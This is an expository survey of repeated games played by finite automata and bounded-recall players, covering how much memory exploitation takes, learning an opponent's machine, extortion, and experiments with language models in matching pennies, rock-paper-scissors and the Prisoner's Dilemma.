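Gemini followed the theory closely, and nearly all of the sampled explanations for its moves in the 75% tournament mentioned how soon the match might end. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least reason to cooperate. In these evolutionary tournaments, strategies that scored well became more common. The number of Gemini players grew from two to 16 out of 24, while GPT-4o mini died out.

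Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed during each one. When a match has a 75% chance of ending after each round, three in four matches last a single round, so GPT-4o mini's 95.7% cooperation rate mostly measures its opening move. In the tournament with a 10% chance of ending, where matches were longer, it cooperated only 15.5% of the time after an opponent exploited it.

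## How much more memory does it take to exploit a limited opponent?

In matching pennies, one player wins whatever the other loses, so they have nothing to agree on. Extra memory helps a player only if it makes the opponent's moves easier to predict. A player gets its mixed security level of 0 if its moves look like coin tosses, but only its pure security level of −1 if the opponent can predict them.

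Suppose the smaller player can use machines with up to n states, and the larger player can use machines with up to m. Each player picks a machine before the game, possibly at random, in which case the opponent knows the probabilities but not which machine was picked. Both machines then play deterministically.

### A secret cycle of coin tosses

Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, proved that in any two-player zero-sum game, a moderately larger automaton gives a player almost no advantage. Suppose the smaller automaton has n states and the larger has m. If the logarithm of m becomes negligible compared with n as both grow, the smaller player can secure an average payoff close to its mixed security level. This holds when m is any fixed power of n, even n to the power 100.

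The smaller player defends itself by secretly tossing a coin n times before the game. It then uses a machine with one state per toss, which ignores the opponent and plays the results in order, over and over.

When a cycle begins, the larger player's machine is in one of its m states. Its moves during the cycle depend only on that state and the tosses since then, so it has at most m ways of playing. The chance that a given way guesses noticeably more than half the tosses correctly falls exponentially with n, and the chance that any of the m ways does so is at most m times as large. So the larger player can profit only if m also grows exponentially with n.

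In matching pennies, a standard estimate for the best of m such guessers puts the larger player's average winnings at no more than √(2 ln m / n) per round. If the larger player has the square of the smaller player's states, the limits are:

| Smaller player's states | Larger player's states | Larger player wins at most, per round |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.17 |
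| 10,000 | 100 million | 0.06 |
| 1 million | 1 trillion | 0.007 |

Neyman notes that the proof gives a stronger result, which also covers a larger machine that can read the round number, as long as it could be in at most m different states in any given round. This is because the round number alone does not reveal the tosses.

A player with far more memory than its opponent doesn't need to keep its moves secret. Neyman shows that some fixed sequences are safe against every machine that is small enough compared with the sequence's length. For example, there are about 10^58 machines with 20 states and two actions, and the same kind of counting shows that some sequence of 10,000 tosses loses at most 0.17 a round to any of them. This holds even if the opponent has seen the whole sequence in advance, because a 20-state machine is too small to follow it.

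### Guess, and try again

With enough states, the larger player can win nearly every round. Ben-Porath first proved this with a machine that identifies its opponent and then exploits it. Against a 20-state opponent, that construction allows for about 2 × 10⁵⁹ states. Neyman describes a much smaller machine that works by guessing. If the opponent has n states and k actions, this machine needs a little more than kⁿ states, or a little more than 2ⁿ in matching pennies.

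The machine consists of many rows of n states. Each row contains a random guess at the opponent's next n moves and a random guess at where those moves start to repeat. It works as follows:

1. In each state of a row, the machine plays the winning reply to the move it predicts.
2. If all n predictions are right, it jumps back to the position where it has guessed that the repetition starts, and goes on predicting from there.
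3. As soon as a prediction is wrong, it moves to the next row and starts again with new guesses.

A row of n predictions is long enough because the opponent has only n states. As long as every prediction is right, each of the opponent's states always gets the same reply and leads to the same next state, so the opponent must enter a loop within n rounds. If the row has the right starting point for that loop, the larger player wins every round from then on.

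A 20-state opponent can play 1,048,576 different sequences of 20 moves, and its loop can start at any of 20 positions. Each row therefore has at least a 1 in 21 million chance, roughly, of being right. With 63 million rows, or about 1.3 billion states, the machine has at least a 95% chance of finding a right one. Most wrong rows fail within a round or two, but the search can still take tens of millions of rounds.

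The larger player can also win without guessing randomly. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (2020) proves that, for every n, a single fixed machine wins all but finitely many rounds against every n-state opponent. Its size is 2^n times a polynomial in n, and no machine much smaller than 2^n can do the same.

### Between breaking even and losing every round

*Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) finds how many states the larger player needs to predict nearly every move in any two-player game, whatever the payoffs. The threshold is a^n, where n is the smaller player's number of states and a is the number of actions available to whichever player has fewer. In matching pennies the threshold is 2^n, but the larger player already wins almost every round with about 1.999^n states, so the smaller player's payoff does not drop suddenly at the threshold.

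Below the threshold, the larger player can predict part of the sequence. A machine with 2 to the power Rn states, where R is between 0 and 1, can retain at most Rn bits about n coin tosses. It cannot reproduce the whole sequence, but it can produce an approximation, much as a compressed image loses some detail. Peretz (2013), in *Learning Cycle Length Through Finite Automata*, gives the exact limit in matching pennies when the smaller player ignores its opponent's moves, building on a 2008 paper by Neyman. The larger player's predictions are wrong in a fraction δ of rounds, where

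−δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂ (1 − δ) = 1 − R.

The left side is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability δ, which measures its unpredictability in bits. For long cycles, this gives:

| Larger player's states | Size when n = 1,000 | Moves predicted | Smaller player averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(0.1n) | about 10^30 | 68% | −0.37 |
| 2^(0.25n) | about 10^75 | 79% | −0.57 |
| 2^(0.5n) | about 10^150 | 89% | −0.78 |
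| 2^(0.9n) | about 10^271 | 99% | −0.97 |
| 2^n | about 10^301 | 100% | −1 |

A smaller player whose machine responds to the opponent might do better than this. Neyman conjectured in 1997 that, for a fixed R, the payoff approaches a limit as the machines grow, except perhaps at one critical value of R. Neyman and Spencer ruled out a jump at the top of the range but left the rest of the conjecture open.

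All of these results cap each player's number of states. *Equilibrium payoffs in repeated two-player zero-sum games of finite automata* (Baskov, 2019) instead lets players use any number of states but deducts a fixed amount from their payoff for each one. As that amount goes to zero, the equilibrium payoff approaches the value of a single round, which is 0 in matching pennies.

Exploitation fails in Baskov's game because it takes so many more states than defence. Suppose each state reduces a player's payoff by a billionth of a point per round. A player can then protect itself with a million secret tosses, which lower its payoff by 0.001 points a round. Its opponent can win at most 1 point a round, so it has no reason to use more than a billion states. With that many, it wins less than 0.007 points a round.

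### A long recall against a short one

In 1988, Lehrer proved a similar result for bounded recall. A player who recalls n rounds can secure nearly its mixed security level unless the opponent's recall grows exponentially with n. This fits Ben-Porath's theorem, because in matching pennies a player who recalls n rounds can distinguish up to 4^n records.

In Neyman's version of the proof, the player again draws a secret cycle of coin tosses, but the cycle is far longer than the player's recall. The player can still find its place because the sequence of the last n tosses almost always appears only once in a random cycle.

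Suppose a player recalls 40 rounds and draws a cycle of 100,000 tosses. The chance that any stretch of 40 tosses appears twice is below 0.5%, and if one does, the player can draw again. An opponent who recalls 1,000 rounds, 25 times as many, can still win at most about 0.17 a round by the earlier estimate.

### How many rounds does exploitation take?

A real game may end before the player with more memory has learned enough to profit. The natural way to test this is to have a player with unlimited memory play a machine with n states for a known number of rounds, T.

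Neyman and Okada showed in 2000 how such an opponent can limit its mistakes. It starts with a list of every machine the smaller player could be using. Before each round, it predicts the move that the largest number of machines on the list would make. If the prediction is wrong, it strikes off every machine that would have made the predicted move. If the smaller player has only two actions to choose from, each wrong prediction removes at least half of the list.

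Against a 20-state machine, the opponent can predict wrongly at most 192 times, however long the game lasts, because each wrong prediction at least halves the list of possible machines and more than 192 halvings would leave none. The smaller player's average is then at most about −0.62 over 1,000 rounds and −0.96 over 10,000. Drawing its machine at random and in secret doesn't help the smaller player, since every machine it could draw is on the list. But the opponent needs enough memory to track which machines remain.

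*Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall* (Neyman and Okada, 2009) proves the same limit for any finite set of strategies. The number of wrong predictions is at most the base-2 logarithm of the number of strategies. For n-state machines, this logarithm grows in proportion to n log n. If the game lasts much longer than n log n rounds, the unlimited opponent therefore drives the smaller player to its pure security level.

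That settled one half of another conjecture Neyman made in 1997, which puts the dividing line between exploitable and safe machines at about T / log T states. The other half is that a machine becomes safe once its size grows faster than T / log T, which Neyman and Spencer still listed as a conjecture in 2008. A machine with T states is certainly safe because it can use a separate secret toss in every round, so only machines between these two sizes are in doubt.

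Neyman proves that a player with bounded recall, who remembers only the last n rounds, can hold its mixed security level against an unlimited opponent for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with n. For example, a player who recalls 40 rounds can make 100,000 coin tosses with less than a 0.5% chance of repeating a stretch of 40. Neyman also conjectured that the opponent can exploit the player in games longer than some larger exponential function of n. This follows from the 2000 result, because a player who recalls n rounds is a machine with at most 4 to the power n states.

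Neyman and Okada (2009) show that a player whose recall grows during the game can secure its mixed level indefinitely against an opponent with full recall, provided its recall in round t is at least a certain multiple of log t. Each time the game doubles in length, the player needs to recall only a fixed number of additional rounds, so the share of the past it needs to remember shrinks towards zero. If its recall stays below a smaller multiple of log t, it can secure only its pure level.

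Exploitation can also be quick when the smaller player ignores its opponent. Peretz constructs a fixed machine with about 2 to the power Rn states that wins the amounts in the table above and settles into its final loop within about 4n rounds. Against a cycle of 1,000 tosses, that is slightly more than 4,000 rounds, so the number of states is a far greater obstacle than the number of rounds.

### What unequal memory does to agreements

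In games where both players can gain, security levels determine which agreements are possible. Ben-Porath shows that the equilibrium payoffs of two-player games approach the full range of the folk theorem if both machines grow and the logarithm of the larger machine's size becomes negligible relative to the smaller machine's size. To punish a departure from the agreement, a player may have to switch to a secret random cycle of actions instead of a fixed action. With more than two players, the theorem gives only upper and lower limits, because several players may be able to coordinate a punishment.

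Suppose we add a third action, "truce", to matching pennies. If both players choose it, each gets half a point. If only one does, that player loses a point to the other. Each player's mixed security level is still 0, so when their automata are not too different in size, they can sustain a permanent truce worth half a point per round to each.

In a game with three actions, a larger player with well over 3 to the power n states can predict nearly every move the smaller player makes. It can then win about 1 point a round whatever the smaller player does, so it has no reason to accept a truce at 0.5. Under Neyman and Spencer's version of the folk theorem, the larger player's floor rises to 1 and the smaller player's falls to −1. In the limit, the only equilibrium payoffs are those in which the larger player always wins.

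The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such threshold. Its pure and mixed security levels are both 1, so a player with unlimited memory cannot push a two-state opponent's payoff below 1. Predicting the opponent's moves also doesn't guarantee a gain. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) notes that, outside zero-sum games, a player cannot always beat its security level just because its opponent uses little randomness. For example, an opponent that always defects is predictable, but no player can earn more than 1 against it.

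### Private randomness in AI agents

Matching pennies resembles a dispute over inspections in which a buyer's agent checks some deliveries and a supplier's agent decides which ones to underfill. The checks don't deter the supplier's agent if it can predict them.

The guarantee in Ben-Porath's theorem holds for the smaller player only while its randomly chosen machine remains secret. An opponent who knows which machine was chosen can exploit it without reaching the exponential threshold. The opponent needs no more states than that machine has, and only one state if it can also read the round number.

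An AI agent can lose this secrecy even if nobody leaks its notes. If the operator sets the model to always choose the most probable token, and this makes its output deterministic, anyone with the same model and prompt can run a copy and see the agent's next move in advance. Sampling does not help if the other side knows the random seed, because the copy can use the same one.

Partial secrecy gives partial protection. Peretz, in *The Entropy Method and Repeated Games with Bounded Memory*, presents an inequality by Neyman and Okada that measures it. Suppose a player draws a whole sequence of T moves, X, in advance, and the opponent uses a strategy τ that may depend on some information about the draw. If a and b stand for the two players' moves in a typical round, then

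I(a; b) ≤ H(a) − H(X)/T + I(X; τ)/T.

H measures randomness in bits, and I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality limits how often the opponent can match the player's moves, and that limit rises as the draw becomes less random or more information about it leaks. If a player draws 1,000 fair tosses and the opponent learns 100 bits about them, the right side is 0.1 bits a round. The opponent can then predict at most about 68% of the moves, and the player loses no more than 0.37 a round. If all 1,000 bits leak, the inequality no longer limits how many moves the opponent can predict.

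By the same reasoning, a short seed gives little protection. Suppose an agent's sampling depends on a secret 32-bit seed, and the opponent knows everything else and can reproduce the agent's behaviour for every possible seed. Each mistake lets the opponent rule out at least half of the remaining seeds, so it mispredicts a choice between two actions at most 32 times. If the agent is deterministic and its secret is which of 1,000 known prompts it uses, the limit is nine mistakes. Running a copy of the agent for every candidate may take a lot of compute, but 1,000 copies take only a modest amount.

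Storing a long list of secret coin tosses in the agent's notes is a weaker defence than the theorem suggests. A machine needs a million states to follow a cycle of a million tosses, but an agent can record its place in the cycle with 20 bits. The agent must also store the tosses, which takes a million bits. The theory treats them as part of the machine's diagram and doesn't count them separately.

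An opponent that records a million moves needs about as much storage as the agent's list. That storage can hold 2 to the power of a million different records, enough to reach the exponential threshold. So if memory is measured in stored text, the opponent needs roughly as much as the agent, not exponentially more. Ben-Porath extends the theorem to other measures of complexity, but only those that stay fairly close to the number of states, and the length of an agent's notes does not.

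A player can avoid the problem by tossing a fair coin in every round, which takes only one state and breaks even on average against any opponent. Neyman and Okada's 2009 results show that in matching pennies, a player limited to an average of half a random bit per round can guarantee a payoff of −0.5 per round and no more. Tossing a fair coin in every other round achieves this, because the opponent wins the predictable rounds and breaks even in the others.

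An operator could apply this by giving the buyer's agent a tool that draws an unpredictable number before each delivery. The agent would inspect the delivery whenever the number falls in a set range. Even if the supplier's agent knew the model, the prompt and the inspection rate, it couldn't predict the next inspection. The number would have to stay out of any log the supplier's agent can read before shipping.

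## How does a player learn which machine it faces, and what can it gain?

A player that has its opponent's diagram can quickly find the best reply by looking for the loop of states with the highest average payoff. Usually, though, a player has no diagram and may know only that the opponent is one of several machines, or that it has a limited number of states. The player has to learn the rest from the opponent's moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this can lower the player's payoff, because the opponent may punish the moves that would reveal the most about it.

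### Replying to an opponent drawn from a list

In 1988, Itzhak Gilboa showed that a player can efficiently compute a best reply to a fixed number of opponents whose machines it knows, but that the problem becomes computationally hard if the number of opponents can grow. The player has to track every opponent's state at once, and ten machines with ten states each have ten billion combinations of states.

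Ben-Porath found a similar pattern in 1990 for a single opponent that draws its machine at random from a list the player knows. The player can find a best reply efficiently if the length of the list is fixed. If the list can be any length, no efficient method exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

A simple construction shows why planning against a list of possible machines is much harder than planning against one. Suppose every machine on the list defects for the first 20 rounds while it checks the player's moves against its own condition. One machine might require the player to do at least one of three things: cooperate in round 3, defect in round 8 or cooperate in round 15. If the player meets the condition, the machine cooperates forever from round 21. If not, it defects forever. The player can earn 4 a round against every machine on the list only if its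 first 20 moves meet all the conditions at once. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is the satisfiability problem, a standard hard problem in computer science. A computer can try all million or so sequences of 20 moves, but each additional opening round doubles the number of sequences. Each machine needs at most 41 states, and the player learns nothing about which machine it faces in the opening rounds because all the machines behave identically.

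### Replying to an opponent with bounded recall

A best reply to an opponent with bounded recall is easier to compute if the recall is short. *K-Memory Strategies in Repeated Games* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) studies an opponent whose moves depend only on the last k rounds. In an infinitely repeated game, some best reply also needs only the last k rounds, even if the opponent randomises its moves. For every k, there are opponents against whom k − 1 rounds are not enough. To compute the reply, the player considers every possible record of k rounds. The number of records grows exponentially with k, so the calculation soon becomes impractical.

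If the game has a known last round, the player may need more memory than its opponent. Tit for tat recalls one round, but the best reply to it is to cooperate until the last round and then defect. A player that recalls only a few rounds, all of them mutual cooperation, cannot tell when the last round has come. Chen and colleagues prove that against some opponents that recall one round, no fixed length of recall is enough to play a best reply in games of every length.

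*Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) extends these results to games in which the players' moves also change the situation they face, as when two sellers run down a shared stock. If no opponent recalls more than K rounds, a player can play a best reply by recalling K rounds. For every K, there is also an equilibrium in which all players recall K rounds.

The difficulty returns when the opponent draws its strategy from a list before the game. Suppose that in matching pennies the opponent is equally likely to show heads in every round or tails in every round. After one round, the player knows which and can win every round from then on. If the opponent instead tossed a coin in every round, earlier rounds would not help the player predict later ones.

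The best reply to an opponent drawn this way can depend on the whole history, because any early round may hold the clue that identifies the opponent. In the longer version of their paper, Zhu and Lin (2025) prove that computing this reply is as hard as solving a "contextual" decision problem, in which some hidden feature stays fixed throughout. No program can solve every problem in the broader class where the hidden feature may change. Zhu and Lin suspect that the fixed kind is no easier, but nobody has proved this. Deterministic machines are easier to handle because the player only has to track which machines still fit the history and what state each is in, and there are finitely many possibilities.

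### Identifying a machine by experiment

Always-cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger all cooperate for as long as the player does, so a player who never defects cannot tell them apart. One defection followed by two rounds of cooperation is enough to separate them:

| Player's move | Always-cooperate | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: D | C | C | C |
| Round 2: C | C | D | D |
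| Round 3: C | C | C | D |
| Best from round 4 on | Defect, for 4 a round | Cooperate, for 3 a round | Defect, for 1 a round |

Computer scientists have general methods for learning an unknown automaton. Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm runs a set of test sequences after different histories of inputs and records how the automaton responds. It treats two histories as leading to the same state if every test has given the same result after both. A teacher then checks the learner's proposed automaton and, if it is wrong, supplies an input sequence on which it fails. The learner uses that sequence to separate histories it had wrongly merged. The number of experiments grows only as a power of the number of states.

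Angluin's learner can restart the automaton at any time, which a player in a repeated game cannot do. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire replaced the restart with a "homing sequence", a series of inputs after which the automaton's responses reveal which state it has reached. For the machine that punishes a defection with three rounds of D, three cooperative moves in a row are a homing sequence because they leave the machine in its cooperative state wherever it started. The player can begin the next experiment from there.

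David Carmel and Shaul Markovitch applied these ideas to games in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally* (1998). Their agent keeps several possible models of its opponent and a probability for each. It judges a move by its effect on long-run payoff, including the value of what the move would reveal about the opponent. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, this worked better than the other exploration methods they tried.

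### When a test cannot be undone

In the example above, a player that tests tit for tat gains a point in round 1, loses three in round 2 and then returns to cooperation, so it ends up only two points behind. If it runs the same test against grim trigger, it loses two points in every round from then on.

A player who always cooperates earns a long-run average of 3 against all three machines. A player who runs the test averages 4 against always-cooperate, 1 against grim trigger and 3 against the other machine. If the machines are equally likely, the tester's expected average is 2⅔, so the player does better without the test. The test raises the expected average only if always-cooperate is more than twice as likely as grim trigger.

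In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang call strategies like grim trigger "vengeful" because they may punish a player forever for one early move. Gilboa and Samet had excluded such strategies by considering only machines that can get from any state to any other. Fortnow and Whang keep them but give the learner a "grace period" and compare it only with strategies that would have made the same moves during that period.

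By this standard, one computable strategy eventually plays optimally against every finite automaton. It first tries to move the automaton into a group of states that it cannot leave, and then learns how those states work. Grim trigger has only one such group, its punishment state, so the strategy would deliberately trigger the punishment and then earn only 1 a round. The standard doesn't count this against the strategy because the defection falls within the grace period, although a player who had kept cooperating would have earned 3 a round.

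Learning can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang consider machines that defect until the player enters a secret password, such as a sequence of 20 moves. The machine then cooperates for as long as the player defects, so the player earns 4 a round. If the player cooperates, the machine returns to its starting state. A machine with a 20-move password needs only 21 states. But for any fixed way of searching, some password will take the player more than a million rounds to enter, and until it does so it earns at most 1 a round. Each extra move in the password doubles this time.

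In matching pennies, by contrast, a player can learn to beat any finite automaton in a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's number of states. A player who predicts the next move correctly always wins the round, so the opponent cannot withhold a reward or impose a punishment. Every lost round also shows the learner an error in its diagram of the opponent, as a counterexample from Angluin's teacher would. A password machine in the Prisoner's Dilemma provides no such counterexamples, because it plays exactly like always-defect until somebody finds the password. Fast learning in matching pennies is consistent with the exponential threshold on the number of states needed to exploit a smaller machine, because a learner that stores even a modest amount of information has an enormous number of possible states.

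The contrast is even sharper if the opponent can be any program that runs in polynomial time. In matching pennies, one computable strategy still does as well as possible against every such program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Fortnow and Whang construct a program that has a best reply, but every computable reply earns at least a point a round less than the best one, even after a grace period. They also show that some randomising automata have no best reply, even in matching pennies, because the player can always improve slightly on any strategy.

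### Extortion

A player who learns can itself become a target. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortion strategies, which recall only the last round and hold the two players' average payoffs to a fixed relation:

s₁ − 1 = χ(s₂ − 1).

Here s₁ is the extorter's average payoff, s₂ is its opponent's, and 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortion factor χ is greater than 1. If χ is 3, the extorter's gain over the mutual defection payoff is three times its opponent's.

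With the payoffs used here, the extorter can enforce this relation by defecting if the opponent defected in the previous round and cooperating with probability (3 + χ) / (1 + 3χ) if the opponent cooperated. For χ = 3, that probability is 0.6.

Each time the opponent cooperates, it loses 1 point and the extorter gains 3. In the next round, the extorter cooperates in return 60% of the time, so on average the opponent gains 1.8 points and the extorter loses 0.6. Each cooperative move by the opponent therefore earns it a net 0.8 points and earns the extorter 2.4. The opponent's reasons for cooperating don't affect this ratio, so a longer memory cannot change it.

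An opponent that adjusts its behaviour to raise its own payoff will learn to cooperate all the time, since every cooperative move gains it 0.8 points. It then averages 1.8 and the extorter 3.4. The opponent could refuse to cooperate, but it would then earn only 1. Other opponents give the extorter much less:

| Opponent | Extorter averages | Opponent averages |
|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 3.4 | 1.8 |
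| Tit for tat | 1 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 |
| Another extorter | 1 | 1 |

Tit for tat holds the extorter to a payoff of 1. It returns exactly as much cooperation as it gets, while the extorter returns only 60%, so cooperation between them dies out.

The table also shows why extorters do poorly in an evolving population. If everyone extorts, everyone earns 1, but a newcomer that always cooperates earns 1.8, so it spreads. An extorter among tit-for-tat players earns 1, while the others earn 3 with each other. Among players who always cooperate, extorters earn more than average only until they make up a third of the population, because they meet each other more often as they spread.

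Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze made this objection in 2013, and their simulations showed that extortion strategies are evolutionarily unstable. The same year, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that extortion can help cooperation get started in large populations but does not last there. It survives in very small populations, where outscoring one's opponent matters more than getting a high score. It also succeeds when two separate populations evolve against each other, where it benefits the population that evolves more slowly.

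### Can language models work out a simple opponent?

Rock-paper-scissors is a good test of whether language models can learn an opponent's rule because, like matching pennies, it gives the opponent no way to punish a player for predicting its moves. Zheng, Zhou and Wang used the game to compare models with people in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, which has the same title as Halpern's paper on costly computation. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 each played three 50-round games against each of two simple bots. After a round with a winner, one bot had an 80% chance of playing the move that had just won, and the other had an 80% chance of playing the move that had just lost. After a tie, both chose at random.

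The table gives the average number of wins minus losses per game:

| Player | Bot that favours the last winning move | Bot that favours the last losing move |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +12.33 | −6.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −3.67 | −5.67 |
| Claude 3.5 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| o1 | +5.33 | −6.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +7.00 | −20.33 |
| Claude 3.7 | +6.00 | +0.67 |
| Average of the models | +4.50 | −6.44 |
| People | +2.01 | +6.42 |

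A player who knew either bot's rule would finish about 30 wins ahead on average, and neither the models nor the people came close to that. Some of the differences between models may be luck, because over three games a player who chose at random would often be three or four wins ahead or behind. DeepSeek-R1's −20.33 is far outside that range.

One habit largely explains why the models beat one bot and lost to the other. After a loss, they tended to switch to the move that neither side had just played, such as paper after rock had beaten scissors. Paper beats rock, so this works against the bot that favours the last winning move, but it loses to scissors, which the other bot favours. The models hardly changed this habit from one bot to the other, which suggests that their +4.50 came from a habit that happened to suit the opponent. People did adapt to the bot that favours the last losing move.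 Against it, they became over 20 percentage points more likely to repeat a winning move, which is the right response.

More recent models adapt much better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four models with 411 people who had faced the same 15 bots. Each model played each bot 20 times, in games of 300 rounds. Some bots had a fixed rule based on the last moves, which they followed 90% of the time, while others looked for patterns in the player's moves and tried to exploit them.

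Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner. People eventually reached a similar win rate. No player did much better than chance against the most complex of the fixed rules. The fourth model, the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, won less often as the games went on, perhaps because it could not make good use of a long history. People and GPT OSS 120B lost to the two hardest pattern-seeking bots more often than a random player would have, while the three stronger models did slightly better than random play.

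Wang and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to find short programs that predict each player's moves. The program for people tracks how often the opponent plays each move. The programs for the two Gemini models track how often each move follows each previous one, and the program for GPT-5.1 keeps a larger table of such counts. These programs fit the moves well, but they may not describe how the models choose. If they roughly do, the stronger models' advantage comes from keeping a more detailed record of their opponents.

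### Finding out who will cooperate regardless

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who identifies an unconditional cooperator can exploit it in every round. Chaipat Tirapongprasert carried out the experiment with the 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, with guidance from Das and Dube. In that experiment, a defector earned 5 against a cooperator, instead of the 4 used here. At the end of the model's reasoning in each round, Tirapongprasert measured the probability that it would name the right opponent and the probability that it would defect. Against always-cooperate, the probability of naming the right opponent averaged 0.65 in rounds 1 to 10, 0.98 in rounds 11 to 20 and 1.0 in the last ten. The probability of defecting rose with it, from 0.60 to 0.92 and then 0.98. In one game, the model cooperated for the first seven rounds and defected in every round after that.

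Defection became more likely against other opponents as well, whether or not it was the best reply:

| Opponent | Probability of defecting, rounds 1–10 | Rounds 21–30 | Best reply from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 0.60 | 0.98 | Defect |
| Random moves | 0.75 | 0.93 | Defect |
| Grim trigger | 0.63 | 0.93 | Cooperate |
| Tit for tat | 0.55 | 0.73 | Cooperate |

The rise against always-cooperate is therefore weak evidence by itself that the model had learned whom to exploit. The order of its reasoning is better evidence. Against always-cooperate, the model's view of the opponent typically settled 40% of the way through its reasoning, and its choice of move settled only at the end. In one round that Tirapongprasert traced sentence by sentence, the model became confident that the opponent always cooperated and decided to defect about five sentences later.

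This tendency to defect can hurt the model when it faces grim trigger. In those games, the model gave grim trigger an average probability of only 0.18 to 0.29, because grim trigger plays exactly like always-cooperate until someone defects. By the time the model could have distinguished the two, its own defection had already set off the punishment.

But an early defection was not necessarily a mistake. Under the prompt, each round had a 70% chance of being followed by another. A player who thought always-cooperate, tit for tat and grim trigger equally likely could expect about 10.1 points from a game that began with the three-round test, slightly more than the 10 from steady cooperation. If defecting against a cooperator earned only 4 points, a game that began with the test would yield about 8.7. Whether a player should test its opponent depends on how much it could gain from exploiting a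 cooperator and how long it expects the game to last.

### Exploiting an opponent while it learns

In all of these experiments, the opponents' rules stayed fixed. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) studies an opponent that learns, so its rule changes during training. Two copies of Gemma 2, a language model with two billion parameters, played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used here. After every 20 rounds, the learner adjusted its weights to make moves that had earned high payoffs more likely. Its prompt contained only the last round.

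The other copy, called the shaper, also saw a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. It adjusted its own weights only after five 20-round games, by which time the learner had been through several updates. Training therefore rewarded the shaper for moves that changed the learner's future behaviour in its favour. When both copies were ordinary learners, they ended up defecting and earned 1 each. With a shaper, the results after training were very different:

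| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Learner facing the shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |

The shaper began by cooperating often, cut back sharply, held steady for a while and then slowly reduced its cooperation to almost nothing. The learner kept cooperating throughout. The results were similar for learners with different initial levels of cooperation. Giving an ordinary learner a count of past outcomes within each game did not produce the effect, so the shaper's advantage did not come from extra information alone.

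Garcia Segura and colleagues point out that 3.96 is more than any extortion strategy could earn. Extortion leaves the opponent with at least 1, so the extortioner can average at most 3⅔. Extortion works by making cooperation the opponent's best reply, but the shaped learner could have earned ten times as much by always defecting. In matching pennies, the learner could have broken even by tossing a coin, but training had made its moves almost completely predictable. The shaper had exploited a weakness in how the learner updated its weights. Both players had stopped learning before the final games, so the 0.10 does not show how long a learner would keep playing this way if its training continued.

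The same method can also lead a learner to cooperate. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, both players learned to cooperate and the learner earned 2.86 a round. The learner's payoffs were unchanged, so the outcome depended on how much the shaper gained from mutual cooperation.

The experiments used one small model that could answer only with a single token, so larger models may be harder to shape, or better at shaping others. The method also needs an opponent that trains on its dealings with the shaper. An agent whose weights stay fixed during a contract can't be shaped this way while the contract runs, but it could be if its operator later trained it on records of those dealings.

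## When does being limited give a player bargaining power?

A player who learns its opponent's machine and then plays the best reply will accept any deal that beats its alternatives. An opponent who expects this can choose a machine that leaves the learner only slightly better off than it would be with no deal.

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality: The Tyranny of the Weak*, study a repeated game between a player with no limits and an opponent who must use a finite automaton. They prove that the unlimited player has a dominant strategy, which does at least as well as any other against every machine the opponent could pick. In effect, the unlimited player works out the machine and then plays the best reply to it forever. But the opponent can predict that reply, and in some games can use it to "blackmail" the unlimited player.

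The theorem covers only machines that can reach any of their states from any other, which excludes grim trigger. Without this condition, the unlimited player may have no dominant strategy, because no strategy can be best against both always-cooperate and grim trigger. If a machine can always return to its earlier states, the unlimited player can recover from any experiment.

### A one-sided deal

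A machine that meets this condition can still demand more cooperation than it gives. Suppose it repeats a cycle of five rounds, defecting in the first three and cooperating in the last two, and requires its opponent to cooperate in all five. If the opponent defects, the machine defects for six more rounds and then restarts the cycle. It has eleven states, five for the cycle and six for the punishment.

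| Opponent's reply | Opponent averages | Machine's owner averages |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Cooperate four times, then defect in the fifth round | 1.18 | 1.91 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |

The opponent's best reply is to cooperate in every round. Both players then earn more than the 1 they would get from mutual defection, but the owner earns 2.6 more and the opponent only 0.2 more.

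The owner cannot gain much more this way. If the machine defects in a share p of rounds while the opponent always cooperates, the opponent averages 3(1 − p) and the owner 3 + p. The opponent can get 1 by always defecting, so p can be at most 2/3 and the owner can earn at most 3⅔, the same ceiling as for extortion strategies. At exactly 2/3 the opponent has no reason to prefer the deal, so the owner must offer slightly more. For example, defecting in 199 of 300 rounds gives the opponent 1.01 and the owner 3.66.

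The order of the rounds also matters. If the machine cooperated in the first two rounds of the cycle, its opponent could cooperate once, defect in the second round and avoid the three bad rounds. Deterring this would take at least 24 rounds of punishment instead of six.

But because the bad rounds come first, an opponent who always defects never sees the machine cooperate and cannot tell it from a machine that always defects. To discover the deal, the opponent would have to cooperate three times in a row with nothing in return. The owner therefore has good reason to announce the deal rather than wait for the opponent to find it.

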